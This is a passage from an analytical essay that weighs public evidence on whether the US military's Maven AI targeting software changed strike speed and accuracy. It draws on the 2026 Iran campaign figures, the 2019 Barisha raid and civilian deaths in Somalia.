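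In 2024 a senior targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That would cut his time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. If he stayed at 30 an hour with Maven, he could use the saved time to look at each target again. He was estimating what he could do, not reporting what he had done, but he evidently saw the benefit as more targets.

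Spending less time on each target does not necessarily mean scrutinizing it less. A reviewer may learn more in 45 seconds with the drone video, the radar track and the positions of friendly troops on one screen than in two minutes of switching between programs. Central Command's version of the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS argues that the software speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no test of either. Soldiers in the corps switched off algorithms when they noticed the accuracy falling, which is at least some evidence that users stayed critical. Switching them off presumably made the soldiers' work slower.

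### The pace in Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign it called Operation Epic Fury. Manson told Hendrix that, by Central Command's account, American forces had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. The command's original figures appear in successive editions of its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (CENTCOM, 2026) and in news reports from Defense One (2026) and Kurdistan24 (*CENTCOM*, 2026). Most are rounded minimums, so daily averages based on them are approximate.

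| Days since the start | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | Defense One |
| 13 | About 6,000 | 417 | CENTCOM |
| 29 (28 March) | More than 11,000 | 313 | CENTCOM |
| 33 (1 April) | More than 12,300 | 325 | Kurdistan24 |
| 38 (6 April) | More than 13,000 | 140 | CENTCOM |

The average over the whole period was about 340 a day. An AFP report published by Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. That range fits the fact sheets, though their figures fall towards its low end.

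The first day was by far the busiest, but it is probably the weakest evidence of fast targeting, even though CSIS uses it when crediting the Maven Smart System with helping to achieve a tenfold increase over what was possible before. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the campaign "the culmination of months and in some cases years" of planning against these targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. If planners had spent six months on the first 1,000 targets, they would have prepared fewer than six a day, which people could do without AI. Maven may have helped them during those months, but in that case its contribution wasn't speed on the first day.

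Software for finding targets quickly should matter more later in a campaign, when the prepared list runs short and launchers have moved, but the pace of strikes was lower by then. Perhaps the military was running out of targets worth hitting, or was limited by its aircraft and munitions. These possibilities are reasons not to treat the number of strikes as a measure of Maven's speed.

Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* explains that the total counts individual missile batteries, radars and launchers as targets, so a single base could account for many. That makes comparisons with other wars doubtful. Airwars found that the United States and Israel declared more targets in the first 100 hours of the Iran campaign than the coalition against ISIS had hit in its first six months, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. But Iran had an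 air force, a navy and missile sites to bomb, while ISIS fighters had few large bases and hid in towns. The newer figure also includes Israel's strikes.

Officials say that AI made a difference. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools could complete in seconds processes that used to take hours or days, though DefenseScoop noted that he named no system. Manson separately reported that it was the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss its performance with AFP at the time, but in September Stanley said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That help could have been anything from finding targets to passing on orders. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who saw Stanley's earlier demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. Manson also cautioned that the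 pace "doesn't have to be because of AI".

### How many minutes for each target?

A faster tempo could leave much less time to check each target. Suppose 50 people each spend eight hours a day checking proposed targets, for a total of 24,000 minutes. If one person checks each target, every target gets equal time, none are rejected, and all checking happens on the day of the strike, they have 240 minutes per target at 100 targets a day and 24 minutes at 1,000. The staffing figure is invented, but the two tempos follow from CSIS's claim of a tenfold increase to 1,000 targets a day.

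Whether 24 minutes is enough depends on how long it takes to gather the data. Suppose also that Cukor's 97 percent applied to these reviewers before they had the software, and that the software speeds up only the gathering.

| Targets per day | Speed of gathering data | Minutes per target | Spent gathering | Left for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | As before | 240 | 233 | 7 |
| 100 | 10 times faster | 240 | 23 | 217 |
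| 1,000 | 10 times faster | 24 | 23 | Less than 1 |
| 1,000 | 30 times faster | 24 | 8 | 16 |

In this example, gathering data ten times faster gives reviewers 30 times as long to think if the tempo stays the same. If the tempo also rises tenfold, they have less than a minute. To keep the original seven minutes at the higher tempo, the software would have to gather data about 14 times faster. Officials who say Maven improves decisions and critics who say it rushes them could therefore both be right about different units. The military hasn't published the figures that would show which situation is more common.

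The assumptions are crude. Reviewers would have half as long for each proposal if they rejected half of what they saw, or if two people had to check every target. The assumption that all the checking happens on the day of the strike fits the start of the Iran campaign worst. With six months to prepare 1,000 targets, the same 50 people would have had 72 hours for each one.

But somebody still has to recheck an old file shortly before the strike, because a military building may have become a school in the meantime. On a day with 1,000 strikes, the 50 reviewers have 24 minutes for each of these last checks, however thorough the first one was.

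### The case for speed

The military responds that slow decisions are dangerous too. A commander who finds a missile launcher before it fires may save the troops it was aimed at. Cooper said the tools let leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and that people would always decide what to shoot and when. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were always "in the loop", according to Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

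Faster analysis can also give a commander more time to decide. Suppose a launcher will be ready to fire in 30 minutes. If staff need 25 minutes to confirm its position and find an aircraft, the commander has five minutes to decide. If software cuts their work to five minutes, he has 25, enough to ask staff to check again or to consult a lawyer.

This argument is good when the enemy sets the deadline. It doesn't apply if the commander spends the extra 20 minutes on four more launchers, and it applies much less to a headquarters building, which will still be there tomorrow. Central Command's fact sheets list headquarters, command centres and intelligence sites as well as missile sites, but they don't show how many of the 13,000 targets could have waited.

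Extra time doesn't help if people with doubts can't reach the person who decides, as happened in Uruzgan. A shared live map, which the Maven Smart System provides, might have helped the captain there more than a faster decision.

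## Did strikes become more accurate?

The public record doesn't show whether American strikes became more or less accurate after Maven arrived. People who built Maven say such software saves civilians, but their best-known examples are strikes in which the military didn't use it. In Somalia, civilian deaths more than tripled in the two years after Maven's arrival, but the military had recently loosened its rules there and was striking more than twice as often.

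### The claim that AI saves civilians

In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike killed ten civilians. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that the civilians would have lived if the project had not been delayed in putting AI on drone camera feeds, and he blamed Google's resistance. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". A Palantir spokesperson called the company's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

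The argument is plausible because many mistaken strikes begin when someone misreads or overlooks something on a screen, and software that detects a person sooner gives the crew time to stop. Maven quickly detected the shepherd, for example, though only in a replay.

The Kabul strike is a harder case than the LinkedIn post suggests. American forces followed a white car for about eight hours and mistook its driver, an aid worker, for an ISIS bomber and his water containers for explosives. The Air Force's inspector general later found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. Detection software might have caught the child in time. But it would have labelled the car a vehicle and the driver a person, which everyone watching already knew. Those labels would not have corrected the mistake that led to the strike.

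The Army's analysts outscored Maven in tests, which contradicts the second team member's claim to Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus answers that AI can spot civilians whom people miss. He still considers the net effect unclear, because commanders who can find targets more efficiently may order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. If the software made strikes accurate enough to cut expected civilian deaths per strike by a third, but commanders struck twice as often, total civilian deaths would still rise by a third.

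### A van in Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat was passing through in a van with two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30. He says the cousins worked as labourers at an olive press and were driving him home.

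NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) gives Barakat's account of what followed. Helicopter fire hit the van and the three men fled. One of the cousins collapsed with shrapnel in his legs, and Barakat was cradling him when the helicopter fired again. The cousins died. Barakat lost his right hand and later part of that arm, and he can use only two fingers of his left hand.

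Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Drawing on the book, Shabibi writes that most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. He takes the vehicle to be Barakat's van. He is probably right, but the general in charge of the raid had called the van "one of the vehicles" that showed hostile intent, so Maven may have detected a different one.

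The military's account comes mainly from a confidential report of June 2020, which NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) sets out the sequence. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where American forces had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead of it, and the troops watched it drive 165 metres. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, then hit the van when it kept going.

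NPR calculated that at 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. Driving the 165 metres at that speed would have taken about 25 seconds, so a warning at the turn would have given him roughly ten times as long. The military says troops had fired two earlier volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors. Barakat says he and his friends saw no such warning.

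Central Command concluded that the men were enemy combatants. Its spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, said that the van had sped up after the warning shots and that the men then ran towards the compound without raising their hands. He also acknowledged that the men had not opened fire and that the military had found no evidence of weapons. Dana Pittard, a retired general who had helped lead the war against ISIS, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves from an approaching van. He also thought the driver's reaction was understandable, since someone who sees a shot in the dark may well speed up.

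The investigation behind the military's conclusion was thin. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which he took as a sign of weapons in the van, but the report could not establish what the explosions were. An analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written one. Nobody interviewed Barakat. The reviewers also objected that photographs of the van lacked metadata, which records when and where a photograph was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, written by an Airwars employee, says that most social media companies remove metadata automatically. It reports no such demand in 93 earlier requests from the military for information.

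After NPR published these findings, the Pentagon opened a second review. Central Command said in the summer of 2024 that it was "nearing the end" of that review and would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). In November 2026 Shabibi wrote that the military had never released the results.

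### A correct detection and a doubtful judgment

If Manson's account is right, the software found a vehicle on the road that people had missed, so Barisha would count as a success in a test of Maven's accuracy.

A box marked "vehicle" does not show who is inside the vehicle. At Barisha, the troops inferred that the men were hostile from the van's direction, its failure to stop and the way its passengers ran. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, told NPR that he would call Barisha a misidentification. In Uruzgan, too, people had treated ordinary behaviour as a threat.

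Better detection can even increase the number of such mistakes. Suppose troops wrongly judge one in 20 of the civilian vehicles they notice to be hostile. If they notice 20 in a month, they make one mistake. If software doubles the number they notice and their judgment stays the same, they make two.

It's hard to know what would have happened in Barisha without Maven. The van might have passed unnoticed, or soldiers on the ground might have seen it later, at closer range and with even less time to think. Early detection helps most when people use the extra time to give a warning or take a second look, but in Barisha the warning came seconds before the strike. The helicopter may have needed the extra time to get into position, but the published parts of the report don't show whether it did.

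### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with those in the two years after. He worked with Airwars, which collects reports of civilian harm. The first three rows below give the counts as Bot Mutiny summarises them, and the last is calculated from them.

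| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he does not conclude that it caused the rise in deaths. He names other causes and writes that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The headlines are easier to misread because they put the arrival of AI and the rise in deaths side by side.

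Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

Even the higher share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful in one period, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the other. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this large would still occur nearly 30% of the time. This calculation treats the strikes as independent, but they weren't entirely, because several often belonged to one operation.

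The strongest rival explanation is that the rules changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, the risk of each one, or both.

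The rules changed about eight months before Maven, so the "before" period includes both strict and looser rules. Harm may already have been rising in those months. In an investigation that appears to cover 2017, The Guardian found that five attacks since July had apparently killed or injured more than 50 civilians, although it could link only two to American aircraft. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 air operations in the four countries and also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm is acceptable. The study used Airwars' data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

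Maven may also have contributed to the increase in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But some operators in Somalia disconnected the software soon after it arrived. The date of Maven's arrival separates the two periods, and nobody outside the military knows whether most of the 153 strikes involved it or very few.

Casualty counts also differ widely by source. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars grades a case as "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and there was a likely or confirmed military action nearby. By early 2020 Airwars had recorded 31 cases in Somalia that were either fair or confirmed by the military, with at least 71 civilians killed since 2007. Africa Command had admitted two deaths, according to Airwars.

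Shabibi's figures add up to at least 104 deaths in four years. More recently, Common Dreams reported Airwars' minimum for the whole period since 2007 as 92, so his comparison probably counts weaker reports that Airwars leaves out of its totals. This matters less if he applied the same standard to both periods he compared, but it could still distort the result if journalists looked more closely at Somalia once the bombing intensified.

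Some of the strikes may not have been American. *Back Again: How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), a study hosted by the Promise Institute at UCLA, identified 329 likely American strikes in Airwars' records. Africa Command had claimed 245 of them. According to the study, the other 84 could be undeclared military strikes, CIA strikes or strikes by another country.

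The Somalia figures are evidence against the strong claim that deploying Maven would by itself reduce civilian deaths, but they are too weak to show whether Maven made a given strike safer or more dangerous. The software might have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused many more, or it might have added to a rise that was already under way.

### What officials have confirmed since

The clearest official statement about Maven's role in strikes came from Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, who told Bloomberg that its algorithms had helped find targets for the strikes of 2 February 2024. American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that day. The United States has acknowledged that the strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Airwars asked in a headline whether he was the first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted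 strike. That remains uncertain, because Moore's statement covers the operation as a whole and doesn't establish that Maven found the target of the strike that killed him.

Officials have said Maven helped in the 2026 Iran campaign, but that doesn't show what part it played in any one strike. On the first day of the campaign, an American missile hit a girls' school and killed more than 165 people, most of them children. At the end of March, the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). A preliminary military inquiry had found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause.

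If the strike relied on an old target file, the missile may have landed exactly where it was aimed. Software that compared the file with recent pictures might have shown that the building was now a school, but software that only moved the file through the system faster would have left less time for someone to notice. Maven's role in the school strike has not been publicly established.

Company claims about the campaign are about output, so they don't show whether strikes became more accurate. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that one person had done the planning for twice as many targets in two weeks as 50 to 100 people had once handled in six months. He gave no figure for how many targets were wrong.

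Outsiders have even less information about other recent strikes. The Pentagon has accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), but it is not known whether Maven played any part in them. In Somalia, Africa Command had counted at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November. It stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), so nobody can use official figures to extend the comparison to Somalia.

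### The data a fair comparison would need

Congress already requires a yearly report on civilian casualties from American operations, and the Department of Defense (2025) submitted one for 2024. These reports could support a comparison if they contained more detail. Airwars found that the 2022 figures for Iraq and Syria gave no date or place for any of the 14 assessed cases.

Each strike record would first need to include whether Maven was used and for what, because finding a vehicle nobody had seen is a different contribution from putting a known target on a map. It would also need to include the rules in force, the terrain, the time of day, and whether planners had weeks or minutes to prepare.

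Researchers could then compare similar strikes with and without Maven. Its expansion in 2018 may offer a natural experiment, because sites presumably received the software at different times. If harm fell at each site soon after it began using Maven but stayed level at sites that didn't have it yet, Maven would be a likely cause. A rule change that affected all sites at once would not produce that pattern.

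Researchers would need to compare about 680 strikes made with Maven and 680 made without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual level of statistical significance, a fall in harmful strikes from one in five to one in seven. Somalia had 217 strikes in total over the four years. The Iran campaign had more than enough targets, but planners may have handled few of them without the software.

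Investigators would also have to look for civilian harm in the same way after every strike, including those that nobody complained about. Otherwise a strike in a town with many phones would seem more harmful than one in a remote valley where the only witnesses died.

Any strikes Maven helped prevent would be the hardest effect to count. If Maven shows a child near a target and the commander calls off the attack, there is no crater or casualty report. To count such cases, the Pentagon would have to record why commanders cancel strikes and whether the warning came from the software or a person.
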